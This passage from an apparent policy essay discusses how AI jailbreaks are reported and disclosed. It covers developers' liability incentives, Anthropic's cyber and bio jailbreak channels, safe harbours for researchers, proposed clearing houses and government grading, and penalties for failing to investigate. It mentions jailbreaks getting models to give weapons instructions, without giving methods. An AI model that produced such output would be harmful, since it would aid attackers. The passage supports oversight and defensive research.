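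Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may ignore reports because they fear liability. The evidence is weak. An email could equally go unanswered because a small team receives too many reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that OpenAI supported SB 3444 before withdrawing its support, but this shows only that OpenAI worries about liability.

Anthropic's two reporting channels are better evidence that outside pressure matters, and they suggest a different conclusion. The company opened its channel for cyber jailbreaks after the export-control order. Researchers can use it without signing a secrecy agreement and can publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. The channel for biological and chemical jailbreaks, which faced no similar crisis, remains closed. Some of the difference may be justified, because a published method for getting weapons instructions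 could be more dangerous than one for finding software bugs, but that would not explain why researchers have to keep quiet about a flaw after Anthropic has fixed it.

The order seems to have made Anthropic more willing to hear about failures, whereas liability is expected to make developers less willing. This is probably because the government already knew about the bypass, so Anthropic had nothing to gain by staying silent and had to show that it could deal with such reports. A developer that fears a lawsuit can still hope that nobody will discover the failure.

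### Safe harbours, outside graders and a duty to disclose

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow certain rules. Researchers need one because trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks developers' usage policies. Existing promises may not protect them, since many companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. A developer could include this protection in a warranty at little cost.

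Lawmakers could also bar victims from using a developer's voluntary tests to prove carelessness. In the example above, victims would then win only one case in five, whether or not the developer had looked for the flaw. Expected damages after a search would fall to $1 million, so a $500,000 search would pay for itself. But the rule would also help a developer that found the flaw and did nothing, cutting its expected damages from $8 million to $2 million. That is a strong argument for protecting only tests whose results the developer promptly acts on.

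Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them on a common scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to repair the flaw before the researcher could publish. Developers would pay for researchers' rewards, and the clearing house would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the repairs took.

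Software companies have used a similar system since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began taking reports of vulnerabilities and coordinating repairs. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the same centre. FLARE-AI still depends on developers choosing to respond.

CNAS would have the government assess jailbreaks. The Commerce Department's testing centre and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and grade it before officials decided how to respond. This might have prevented the argument over Fable 5, because the agencies would have compared it with other models before the order instead of afterwards. But officials who can order a model offline may not be neutral about whether the order was right. Private graders have conflicts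 of interest too. Ramakrishnan points out that leading independent testing organisations often employ former staff of the big developers and depend on those companies for access to their models.

Either body could supply much of what a warranty requires: a dated report, a severity grade from someone other than the developer, and a record of when the repair was ready. It would also quickly discover when one technique worked on several companies' models. Any warranties those companies had given could then become payable in the same week, which would worry an insurer that had covered more than one of them.

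Graders can assess only what reaches them, so Ramakrishnan also considers ways to punish developers that don't look for harm or disclose it. A developer that lost a victim's suit would owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. It could also owe them if it had failed to hire competent independent investigators, and its directors could be personally liable after some catastrophes. In the example above, a developer that doesn't look for harm loses in court only 2% of the time, so the extra damages would have to exceed $125 million, more than the harm itself, to make looking cheaper.

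Ramakrishnan doubts that penalties like these could fully offset the incentive to stay ignorant, and would prefer a law that requires developers to investigate their risks and gives outsiders the power to check that they do. For now, Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. The promise, announced on the day the export controls ended, is voluntary, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant.
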